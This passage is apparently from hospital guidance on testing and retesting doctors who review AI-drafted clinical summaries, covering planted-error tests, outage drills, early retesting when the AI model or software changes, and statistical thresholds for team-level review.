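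| Unaided test on five new cases | Every six months, for doctors who cover outages | A doctor who writes an unsafe summary stops covering outages until they pass again |
| Drills with wrong drafts and outages | Twice a year | The doctor practises a new version |
| Expert check of a random sample of signed summaries | Every year | The hospital adds any new kinds of error to the test |

Each checking test takes about two and a half hours. Splitting the year's forty errors into four sets of ten gives doctors regular feedback and reveals a collapse in performance sooner. A doctor with a true hit rate of 90% would catch six or fewer errors out of ten only about 1% of the time, while a doctor whose rate had fallen to 60% would score that low about 62% of the time. Smaller declines are harder to detect, even over the full year, because a doctor whose hit rate had fallen to 80% would still catch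 at least 34 out of 40 errors about 29% of the time. High-risk drugs need their own minimum, as in the first test.

A doctor who hasn't checked drafts for three months should have a second reader for the next fifty, and take a new checking test before signing alone. Fifty drafts would contain only about two serious errors, one natural and one planted, so supervision can help the doctor get used to the software again but can't establish that they are still competent.

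### When to test early

Everyone should take their next test early if the AI model changes, because the new version may make different errors. Before that test, the hospital should check a sample of the new model's drafts and rescreen the test tasks. Staff should also test early if the hospital introduces new record software, takes on a new group of patients or approves a new high-risk drug that the existing cases don't cover.

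A drop in the team's combined results for planted errors is another reason for a review. If one error is planted each day, the doctors together see about 91 in three months. They have about a 4% chance of missing 15 or more if they still catch 90% of them, and about an 83% chance if they catch only 80%. Fifteen misses should therefore prompt a review, starting with the AI, the software and the workload, because a drop across the whole team is unlikely to be the fault of individual doctors.

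When a serious error reaches a patient, the hospital should investigate it immediately, but one miss is weak evidence that the doctor has become less competent. With 365 dangerous drafts a year and a hit rate of 90%, the average doctor misses about one a year. It is more useful to check whether the test includes errors of that kind. If it doesn't, all the doctors should take a short test on them.

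A real outage provides evidence that no drill can, so experts should afterwards check the summaries that doctors wrote without the AI, and anyone whose work was unsafe should retake the unaided test. The hospital should also bring forward the next unaided test if the AI has run for a year without failing, because in Gan and Gan's model, staff are least prepared when the checker has worked without interruption for a long time.
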